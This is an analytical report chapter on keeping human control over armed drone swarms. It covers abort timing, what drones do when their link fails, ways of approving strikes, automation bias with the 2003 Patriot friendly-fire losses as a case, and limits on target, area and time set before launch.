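*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in emergency response, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can contest and override the system, and how their organisation judges their decisions, and that having a human in the loop is not enough. Twelve drones with a central planner, a display that lists each drone's current task and a working link could meet most of those conditions. Fifty drones that react only to one another probably could not, and an operator may have no way to order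 one particular drone to leave area A.

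## Aborting an attack and what happens when the link fails

A drone that misses an order to leave an area may go on to attack something there. By then the operator has no time to give it a new objective and has to abort the strike before it lands.

### What an order to abort can do

"Abort" can mean any of these orders, which leave the weapon in different states:

- *Withhold fire*: the drone keeps its bombs and flies on.
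- *Break off*: the drone turns away from the target and stays nearby, ready for another order.
- *Return*: the drone flies back to where it came from.
- *Disarm*: the warhead can no longer explode, but the drone may still fly on or crash.
- *Destroy*: the weapon blows itself up or crashes on purpose, away from the target.

In US military radio code, "abort" covers ending an attack before weapons release, according to the *Multi-service tactical brevity code* on Kris Yotam's wiki. That definition suits an aircraft that drops bombs, but many attack drones are themselves the weapon, so to abort an attack, an operator has to turn them away or make them harmless in flight.

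A drone that disarms one second before it reaches an ambulance will probably still crash into it, and a drone that blows itself up over a village may injure people far from the target. Breaking off the attack avoids both problems if the drone still has room to turn.

AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering weapon, advertises that operators can cancel an attack within seconds of impact and resume it later (Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*). In the company's example, the operator sees non-combatants near the target, breaks off, and then attacks the same target again or picks another (ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). Three newer models have the same feature, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions* (2025). None of these announcements gives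 the time the weapon needs to turn away.

When an attack consists of several strikes, an abort can still prevent the later ones. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* reports that bombers running Swarmer's software may carry as many as 25 small bombs each and keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed. The operator can abort the mission, so if they realise after the first bomb that the target was a mistake, stopping the bomber could prevent up to 24 more bombs from being dropped.

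### The abort window

The *abort window* is the time in which an order to stop can still prevent a strike. To calculate it, subtract everything that has to happen first from the time to impact:

abort window = time to impact − (time to notice + time to judge + time to send the order + time for the weapon to obey)

A positive result is the time the operator has to spare. If the result is negative, the order comes too late.

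A pilot who has locked one drone onto a target 400 metres away might have about 13 seconds before impact. If the pilot needs two seconds to notice a child beside the target and two to decide to abort, and the drone needs another three to receive the order and turn away, there are six seconds to spare. A supervisor of twelve drones who needs 15 seconds to notice the child would be too late to abort the attack.

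The time an operator takes to notice a problem is probably the hardest of these to predict. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, reports that people who have only been monitoring a machine often can't regain awareness of the situation quickly enough in an emergency. Many aviation accidents have followed a sudden handover from the autopilot to the pilot. After the Patriot incidents of 2003, the commander in charge asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

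Operators who doubt their own judgment can take longer to decide whether to abort an attack. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues that people will hesitate to override a weapon that is usually right, and will hesitate more as such weapons become more accurate. It urges states to encourage justified interventions, but also to hold people responsible for unjustified ones that cause harm. The second proposal could undermine the first, since an operator with seconds to decide may do nothing to avoid being blamed.

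The last two times depend mostly on the equipment. At Fort Campbell, for example, a broken connection delayed the recall of the falling drones.

### Stopping one attack or all of them

With several drones, the operator may have to go through these steps more than once. Suppose twelve drones are attacking twelve vehicles, two of which are ambulances, and all the strikes will land in 40 seconds. The operator takes 15 seconds to notice that something is wrong, then 15 seconds to judge and stop each attack.

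| Order | Complete after | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the drone heading for the first ambulance | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Then stop the drone heading for the second | 45 seconds | None: it struck 5 seconds earlier |
| Stop all twelve drones with one order | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

A *selective abort* stops only the attacks that are wrong, but in this case it saves only one of the two ambulances. A *total abort* saves both but also stops the ten attacks that were right. If those ten vehicles were rocket launchers about to fire at a town, stopping the attacks could also lead to deaths.

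The number of drones an operator can stop one by one is the time left after noticing, divided by the time each stop takes, rounded down. Here the operator has 40 seconds before impact, takes 15 to notice and needs 15 for each stop, so can stop one drone. If the drones had locked on from 2,000 metres, with about 65 seconds to impact, the operator could stop three. Stopping all twelve would take 195 seconds, including the time to notice.

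A total abort may also be quicker than the table suggests, because the operator only needs to know that something is badly wrong and doesn't have to work out which drone is heading for which vehicle.

The better choice depends partly on the cause of the mistake. If an ambulance has just driven up beside one target, the other attacks are probably still sound, so a selective abort makes sense. If the software has misread the order or the drones are searching the wrong valley, every attack is suspect and the operator should stop them all. But 15 seconds may not be enough for the operator to tell which kind of mistake it is. The law of war can also require people to cancel an attack, as a later section explains.

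In a swarm, stopping one drone may not stop the attack on its target. i-HLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together* reports that with Auterion's Nemyx swarm software, another drone can take over a failed drone's target without an outside command. This is useful when an enemy has shot the first drone down. But if an operator stopped a drone because its target was an ambulance, and the software treated that drone as failed, a second drone could attack the ambulance. A selective abort therefore has to cancel the target for the whole group as well as turn one drone away.

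One way designers can make the choice less painful is to make a total abort reversible. If all twelve drones can break off and circle, the operator can take a minute to find the two mistakes and then send the other ten back. But the enemy gets a warning and time to move, and the drones need enough fuel or battery power to wait. The Israeli Harop can stay in the air for nine hours, and IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, states that an operator can abort its mission. Small drones like those at Fort Campbell could circle for only minutes.

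The other way is to spread out the strikes. If they landed 15 seconds apart, starting at 40 seconds, the operator in the example could stop any number of them in turn, each with 10 seconds to spare. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that an operator with several Harops can go further and select one at a time to search for a target and attack it. This returns the operator to something close to a narrow loop during the attack.

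Armed forces often want drones to strike simultaneously because such attacks are harder to defend against. After a live-fire test in which three drones hit three targets at once, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, spoke of shortening the time from decision to impact until the enemy can't react. Shortening that time also leaves the operator less time to reconsider.

### What it means to lose the link

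An order to stop an attack works only if it reaches the weapon. An enemy can jam the link, a hill can block it, or a radio can fail. These failures may look the same on the operator's screen, even though a drone may fly clear of a hill within seconds and a broken radio won't recover.

The link can also fail in only one direction. If the video fails, the operator can still stop the drone but may not see a reason to. If commands stop reaching the drone, the operator can watch it approach an ambulance but can't stop it.

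Losing contact with the operator is different from losing satellite navigation, though jamming can cause both. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a Krattworks drone that, when it gets lost, can return home or fly on until it picks up its satellite signal again. The operator may still be in contact with the drone when this happens.

Drones in a swarm also have links to one another. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS are developing a network that lets drones keep exchanging information when they have no outside connection (Fraunhofer's *Innovation from above*). Their example is a search for survivors, where this is helpful. An armed swarm with such a network could lose contact with its operator and still coordinate its attack.

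People can switch off some weapons without a link because they are next to them. The crew of a vehicle can deactivate its automatic defence against rockets, for example. Until 2023, US policy exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defended bases and crewed vehicles from special approval only if people alongside could shut them down by hand. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new version dropped this condition, so an exempt weapon can now be on an uncrewed ship. Its supervisor then depends on a link, as a drone's supervisor does.

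### Return, wait, end the mission or carry on

Since no order can arrive without a link, engineers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact. There are four main defaults:

| Default | Effect on human control | Effect on military usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Return | No strike goes ahead while the operator is out of contact | The drone may survive for another mission, but an enemy can end the attack by jamming |
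| Wait | The operator can decide when the link comes back | The attack is still possible, but the target may escape and the drone uses up power |
| End the mission by landing, deactivating or self-destructing | The planned strike doesn't happen, but nobody checks what is underneath the drone | The attack fails and the drone is usually lost |
| Carry on | The operator can't stop the strike or change the target | Jamming the operator's link doesn't end the attack |

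A drone that waits for the link to come back still needs a second default action for when its power runs low. Returning home can fail if the jamming that cut the link also disrupts the drone's navigation.

Boulanin and colleagues report that some existing autonomous weapons deactivate themselves, cancel their mission or self-destruct when they get into a situation that their programming does not allow. The designers decide whether a lost link counts as such a situation.

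A drone that carries on after losing its link may continue towards a vehicle that its operator has already chosen, in which case the operator can no longer reverse that decision. It may also continue to search and choose a vehicle by itself, in which case the operator never made a decision about that vehicle.

US policy used to distinguish explicitly between attacking new targets and continuing attacks on targets an operator had already selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles would not, after a loss of communications, select and attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. It did not require the weapons to break off attacks on targets that an operator had selected.

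The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, omits that sentence. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from senior officials.

The 2023 policy also requires a weapon to attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If it has also lost its link, it can't get that input and must end the attack. But a weapon that loses its link may carry on if it can still attack within the intended time and area.

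### What makers say about a lost link

Each drone running Auterion's swarm software will continue its task by itself even after losing all contact with the operator, according to i-HLS and the Polish technology site CHIP.pl. Neither explains whether the task is always a target that the operator has marked, or can also be a class of targets from which the drone chooses with nobody able to call it back.

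i-HLS adds that commanders can arm or disarm the whole swarm instantly, which would be a total abort. A drone that has lost contact can't receive that order either, and i-HLS does not explain what happens in that case. The company's own product page, Auterion's *Introducing Nemyx*, advertises coordinated attacks in contested environments but mentions neither a stop order nor a lost link.

Auterion's claims about single drones are mostly about the last part of the flight. In its June 2024 release, the company presented Skynode S, a guidance computer with software it described as immune to jamming during the final approach. Meier told DRONELIFE (2024) that once the drone has acquired its target, even jamming the video link doesn't interrupt the operation. Defense Advancement's *Three New Unmanned Systems Products Announced to Support Modern Warfighters* reports that a separate tracking app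 also completes an interception if the link fails in the final phase.

Other makers advertise both human control and autonomous operation. IAI, for example, says its 50-kilogram loitering weapon can abort an attack and attack again, and can also operate fully autonomously. A buyer can't tell from such a list of features whether the operator can still abort after choosing the autonomous mode.

### Should a weapon carry on without its operator?

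One argument for letting a drone continue its attack after it loses its link is that jamming is common. If every drone turned back, an enemy could stop attacks just by jamming them. Meier said that drones with Auterion's guidance hit their targets 100 percent of the time in early use in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40 percent for manually controlled drones that lost contact because of jamming (The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*). Meier does not expect the rate to stay at 100 percent. These figures come from the company selling the product, but CSIS also found a large difference.

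If a drone loses its link to the pilot in the middle of a dive and can't climb away, continuing to the vehicle the pilot chose may also endanger fewer people than an uncontrolled crash nearby.

The argument against letting a weapon carry on after it loses its link is that the operator can no longer abort the attack just when conditions have become uncertain. Puscas values the operator's ability to step in as a safeguard for when other controls fail, or when events on the ground invalidate the assumptions behind a plan. Jamming suggests that an enemy is active nearby, so the situation may well be changing, and the operator can no longer see how. The Department of Defense's 2023 policy lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of weapon failure. *Reentering the Loop* adds that no responsible commander wants a weapon that they can't at least turn off.

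Both arguments are sound, but their weight depends on how long the drone flies without contact. A lost link also matters more when the operator could have reacted quickly. The supervisor in the earlier example needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop one drone. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact and the supervisor hasn't noticed anything yet, a drone that carries on does no more harm than it would have with a working link, because an order to stop would have come too late. A pilot watching a single drone needs only seven seconds, so the same failure removes 13 seconds in which the pilot could still have stopped the attack.

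If the link fails just after a lock from 2,000 metres, the operator loses a real chance to stop the strike, whether controlling one machine or many. If a weapon searches for hours and picks its own target, losing the link at the start removes human judgement from everything that follows. The case for letting a weapon continue without a link is therefore much stronger for the last few seconds of an attack on a target the operator has chosen than for a whole mission.

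A drone could also change its default response to a lost link during the flight. It might return if it loses contact on the way, wait if it is searching, and continue the attack only if an operator has chosen the target and impact is seconds away. An enemy could defeat such a drone by jamming it early, so an armed force using this design would have to accept more failed attacks to keep the ability to abort.

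## Approving or vetoing many strikes at once

Operators have a better chance of preventing a wrong strike before it begins, when they decide whether a machine may attack. An operator with one drone makes this decision about a single target, but many drones can present targets faster than a person can assess them. Armed forces therefore have to decide what happens to the targets that nobody has time to examine.

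### Four ways to authorise force

An operator can approve targets one at a time, approve a batch, or authorise attacks on a class of targets in an area. A fourth option is *management by exception*, in which the machine announces an attack and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators had 30 seconds to veto an attack.

| Form | What the operator judges | What the machines do | If the operator does nothing |
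|---|---|---|---|
| Each target singly | Whether to attack this particular object now | Find the object and propose it | No attack |
| A batch | Whether the list as a whole is acceptable | Decide what goes on the list | No attack |
| A class of targets in an area | Whether anything there that fits the description is a proper target | Decide which objects fit, and attack them | The attacks continue |
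| Firing unless vetoed | Whether to stop an attack the machine has announced | Select the target and go ahead | Attack |

Batch approval can resemble either of the entries next to it in the table. An operator who opens every item on the list is approving targets one at a time, while one who reads only the heading "ten artillery pieces" comes close to authorising a class of targets. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes systems in development that let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", which makes approval mostly a matter of planning (see the next section).

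### Ten targets in one minute

Suppose a group of drones proposes ten targets, the operator has 60 seconds to review them, and a careful look at each takes 15 seconds. The operator can examine only four. If each strike needs approval, the other six proposals lapse. If strikes go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, the drones hit those six targets even though nobody has examined them. In both cases the operator works equally hard, and an official could truthfully say that a human was supervising.

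Now suppose that two of the ten targets are ambulances. The operator picks four targets at random and recognises an ambulance whenever they examine one. With a batch, the operator rejects the whole list if any of the four is wrong. These are the average results:

| Form | Targets examined | Correct targets struck | Ambulances struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target singly | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| A batch | 4 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
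| A class of targets in an area | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Firing unless vetoed | 4 | 8 | 1.2 |

Batch approval does badly because a random sample of four of the ten strikes misses both ambulances one time in three (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7). The operator then approves all ten strikes, including the two mistaken ones.

Requiring approval for each target protects the ambulances, but on average almost five correct targets escape. If those are rockets on their way to a city, the people in the city pay for the delay. Leaving the law aside, striking an unexamined target does more good than harm only if

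(1 − *p*) × *M* > *p* × *H*

where *p* is the probability that the target is wrong, *M* is the loss from letting a correct target go and *H* is the harm from striking a wrong one. With two wrong targets in ten, *M* has to be more than a quarter of *H*. A ship under missile attack could easily meet that condition. Drones looking for parked lorries in a town probably could not.

An approval rule can also fail if it makes the operator hurry. The operator can get through all ten proposals by spending six seconds on each. If the operator misses half of the mistakes at that speed, the drones strike one ambulance on average, even though a human has approved every strike.

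A large supply of targets adds to this pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) relays reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000 that software had helped produce. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of decisions in seconds are probably wrong, and attributes the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. But even at 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours, and at five minutes each it takes more than 3,000. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with software that could propose fifty a day. Shereshevsky worries that this may remove a restraint, because armies used to hold back partly for lack of capacity to strike everything they lawfully could.

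### Why people accept a machine's suggestion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not alert them.

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, explains the bias through two kinds of thinking. Slow, deliberate reasoning needs attention and memory, and stress or haste easily disrupts it. People then fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which serves well for riding a bicycle but has four tendencies that are dangerous in choosing targets:

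- It suppresses doubt. An object that might be a legitimate target quickly becomes one that certainly is.
- It invents causes and intentions. Someone who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles.
- It accepts suggestions and looks for confirmation. If a computer proposes a target, the operator notices whatever supports the proposal.
- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is hunting his goats.

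The last tendency is especially troublesome with many machines, because software selects what the operator sees. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two problems. One is automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. The other is that the system displays only a single "best" target. A careful commander can resist the bias but can't choose a target the system doesn't display.

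### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey proposed a scale of human control in *Staying in the loop* (2016). The criterion for each level in the 2018 guidelines is whether that level allows deliberate reasoning.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human has time to deliberate |
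| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

On Sharkey's scale of human control, a system that needs a human to approve each target is at level 3, and one that fires unless a human vetoes the attack is at level 4. Authorising a class of targets in an area comes closest to level 5, since no human helps choose the individual targets. Sharkey objects to level 4 partly because the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it, which reverses a presumption in the law of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of the scale but would let the required level vary with the weapon's mission, location and task.

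The rejection of level 3 is the most surprising verdict, because many people take human control to mean that a human approves every strike. Sharkey bases it on an experiment by Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. That is a good reason to distrust quick approvals. But someone with ten minutes to consider one proposal may well deliberate more than someone with 30 seconds to choose from a list, even though the scale would put the second person at the higher level of control. Sharkey makes level 2 depend on the time available, and it is not obvious why level 3 shouldn't too.

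### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot shootdowns in the Iraq war are a well-documented case of people supervising a largely automatic weapon. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first.

On 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

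The board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. It listed several contributory factors:

- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other traffic in the area.
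- The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, examined this shootdown and two other incidents: the loss of an American F/A-18 and its pilot, and an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

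With such numbers, even a reliable system can produce mostly false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile (an invented rate), its crews would have seen 41 false alarms and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong four times out of five, even though the system was right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights. The example shows why training people to trust the software was poorly suited to the conditions.

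Sharkey cites the shootdowns as an example of errors caused by a hurried veto. In the British account of the Tornado's loss, however, the missile crew considered the alarm and launched the missile, rather than missing a chance to veto the launch. A rule requiring human approval would therefore not have saved the aircraft, since humans did in effect approve the launch.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would need new software, displays and training. An Army briefing had already urged crews to run the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Manual operation helps only if the crew has some other source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was cut off from most other sources, so more control over the launch would not have helped them identify the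 aircraft.

### What recent experiments found

Two experiments with military personnel found less automation bias than the Patriot case would suggest. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

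People who are reluctant to follow a machine, a tendency researchers call *algorithm aversion*, may reject its correct proposals without catching more of its mistakes. Sources disagree about whether the crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, trusted their system too much or too little. Puscas thinks they trusted it too much, while *What is Human in Judgment?* maintains that the system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected its answer.

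In that paper's aircraft-identification test, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education had ten or seven seconds for each of ten aircraft. They usually then received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct, and the estimated rates when it was wrong were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

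Both groups also failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45 percent of trials, which the paper counts as algorithm aversion. This figure is less informative than it looks because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which 81 Australian cadets operated a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and had to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. The researchers had warned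 the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see whether a person was holding a rifle or a camera. A supervisor with twelve drones and one video feed may be unable to check the label in this way.

Other experiments did find that people follow bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two in which random advice from a robot reduced the accuracy of people's threat identifications by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to reverse a civilian identification than an enemy one, so bad advice may be more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one.

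The studies may disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This suggests that trained soldiers may be less prone to the bias. But the American and Australian cadets judged one target at a time, so they did not face the hardest part of supervising many machines, which is that the next proposal arrives before the operator has finished with the last.

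### Slowing the decisions down

The simplest remedy is pacing, in which the drones propose targets no faster than the operator can examine them. In the example, one proposal every 15 seconds would keep the operator constantly busy. To keep the operator busy less than 70 percent of the time, the threshold from research on workload, the drones would have to space proposals about 21 seconds apart, and ten would take three and a half minutes. Pacing is possible only if the drones can wait and the targets stay where they are.

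None of these studies measured how pacing affects strike approvals. The British inquiry offers some indirect support for pacing, since a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and so does civilian research. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* links time pressure to greater reliance on the machine. It also reviews an earlier experiment in which people matched faces with about 60 percent accuracy after seeing them for 0.2 seconds and almost 90 percent after two seconds. Removing the time limit brought no further gain. Extra time seems to help only until people have taken in the available information, after which they need better information.

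Designers can also force the operator to pause and think. Holland Michel suggests an interface that does not accept an approval until the operator has checked another source for civilians near the target. INSS proposes mandatory checkpoints, enforced review and a log of decisions. Neither presents a test of its proposal, but the idea is plausible, because *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which the most effective designs made people verify the system's output independently.

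A forced check takes time, however, and its effect depends on what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If it lengthens a careful look from 15 to 30 seconds, the operator can examine only two of the ten targets. If each strike needs approval, the other eight proposals lapse. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, the drones strike eight unexamined targets instead of six, which puts more civilians at risk.

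### Adding operators and showing uncertainty

Three operators could examine all ten targets within the minute, though each would be busy 83 percent of the time on average. With four operators, that falls to 63 percent. Adding operators gives up much of the staff savings that made one-to-many control attractive, and people who share a swarm also have to coordinate, as the two commanders at Fort Campbell did. Nobody there had to approve real strikes, so the effect of coordination on approvals remains unknown.

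Displaying the software's uncertainty is easier, and could help the operator decide which four targets to examine. If both ambulances are among the four that the software is least sure about, the operator catches both. The cadets at the US Military Academy responded to such information, changing their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. It made hardly any difference to the comparable members of the public, which suggests that people need training to use such information.

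A display of uncertainty can't reveal a mistake that the software makes with high confidence. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence score based on those criteria might have reassured the crew. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI.

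The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* takes the more radical view that late human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information incomplete. The Tornado case partly supports this. Narrower criteria, written for the missiles Iraq actually had, might have kept the aircraft from appearing as a target, so nobody would have had to catch the error within a minute. But the people who write such criteria can't foresee every broken transponder, and a crew with a better picture of the airspace might still have recognised the Tornado as friendly.

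## Limits set before launch

People can restrict an attack before it begins, even when nobody will have time to examine each target. They can specify what kind of object the machines may strike, where, for how long and with how many weapons, and when the machines must stop. A pilot with one drone depends less on these limits because the pilot can respond to what appears on camera. For a supervisor who has many drones or expects jamming, the limits may provide most of the human control.

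Events after launch can undermine limits set before it. Suppose a commander checks that a valley of 10 square kilometres has no civilians in it, then sends twelve drones to destroy any artillery they find there within an hour. Twenty minutes after launch, families fleeing a nearby town begin to drive into the valley. If someone notices and the link works, the commander can recall the drones. Otherwise, the families' only protection is the limits on target type, area and time.

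### What people can fix in advance

Boulanin and colleagues list three kinds of measures: those that restrict the weapon, those that control the place where people use it, and those that let someone supervise it and step in. The table shows the measures that people can set before launch.

| Limit | What it is meant to prevent | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attacks on anything that doesn't fit the description | Civilian objects can look similar, and civilians can be next to a real target |
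| Area | Attacks anywhere else | Civilians can enter the area |
| Duration | Attacks based on old information | The information gets older from the moment of launch |
| Number and power of weapons | Damage beyond a certain amount | A larger swarm carries more weapons |
| Conditions for stopping | Attacks after a fault, or outside the area or time | The drones have to detect the condition |
| Keeping civilians out | Any civilian presence in the area | It is hard to do in towns or on land the enemy holds |

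Engineers restrict the type of target by writing a *target profile*, a set of measurements that the software treats as signs of a target, such as heat, speed, shape or radio emissions. A narrow profile fits fewer civilian objects than a broad one. AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by two councils that advise the Dutch government, repeats a warning from the campaign group Article 36 that a weapon recognising vehicles by heat and shape might attack a school bus.

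Even a very good profile describes only an object, but legal protection also depends on what people and things are doing. A lorry that carried shells yesterday may be carrying a family today, and its heat and shape would be the same. Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons that attack people will probably always need closer human involvement, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. They accept that live supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances for weapons that attack only equipment.

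Planners can also mark schools and hospitals on a map as places the weapon must not strike. This protects those buildings but not families travelling by car.

A cap on the number of weapons limits the total harm, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate. Twelve drones with one warhead each can make at most twelve wrong strikes. Twelve bombers with 25 small bombs each, the largest load reported for bombers that run Swarmer's software, could make up to 300.

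Conditions for stopping are most effective for events that a drone can easily detect, such as leaving the area, running out of time or developing a fault. None of these happens when the families drive into the valley. The commander could also require the drones to stop if civilians appear, but this works only if the software can recognise civilians.

Keeping civilians out of the area is the most direct protection, and armed forces already do this for some weapons. They declare zones at sea that civilian ships must avoid, or put fences and warning signs around mines. The attacker in the valley can do neither. A broadcast warning might turn some families back, but it would also warn the artillery crews.

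### How the limits combine

A simple calculation shows how much each limit can achieve. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, the drones operate over an area *A* for a time *T*, and the software mistakes a share *p* of the vehicles for artillery. If the drones see every vehicle and have enough warheads, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

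*r* × *A* × *T* × *p*

The table uses invented figures, starting with 0.6 vehicles per square kilometre per hour and an error rate of 5 percent.

| Plan | Civilian vehicles that arrive | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for one hour | 6 | 0.3 |
| 10 km² for half an hour | 3 | 0.15 |
| 5 km² for half an hour | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| 5 km² for half an hour, with an error rate of 1 percent | 1.5 | 0.015 |
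| The same strict limits, but ten times as many arrivals | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10 km² for one hour, with ten times as many arrivals | 60 | 3 |

Because the factors multiply, several moderate restrictions together greatly reduce the danger. The strictest plan cuts the expected mistakes to a twentieth. But the commander sets only the area, the time and, through the profile, part of the error rate. The number of people who flee into the valley depends on events elsewhere, and if it rose tenfold, the strictest plan would cut the expected mistakes only by half.

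The calculation is too optimistic in two ways. First, mistakes tend to come in groups. If the software mistakes a tractor with a long trailer for a gun, it may do so for every tractor in a convoy. Second, the calculation ignores bystanders. If a drone destroys a real gun with a family parked beside it, the software has made no mistake, but the family may still die. A smaller warhead would do more to protect them than a narrower profile would.

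A larger swarm can finish an attack sooner, but it can also make more wrong strikes. Suppose one drone needs half an hour to search a square kilometre. Twelve drones then search the valley in 25 minutes, and fifty do it in six. A commander with fifty drones could set a time limit of six minutes, and the attack would be over before the first family arrived. But within those six minutes, a fault such as a badly written profile could cause fifty wrong strikes instead of twelve. AIV/CAVV add that the risk of technical failure grows as more systems are linked, because nobody can then verify by calculation how they will behave.

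Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts and found no combination of measures that suits every case. When one measure is weak, others have to be stronger. For instance, if an enemy is likely to jam the link or the weapon will operate for a long time, the limits on targets and the conditions for stopping have to be stricter. The researchers expect that in most situations armed forces will need all three kinds of measure: limits on the weapon, control of the surroundings and human supervision. The commander in the valley can't control the surroundings and may lose the ability to supervise, so he has to rely heavily on the limits on the weapon.

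### A Swedish test with a human-drawn map

A test in Sweden in early 2026 used this kind of control with a single drone. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the test, in which a BAE Systems Bofors drone ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People set the parameters of the mission and someone pressed a button to start it. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

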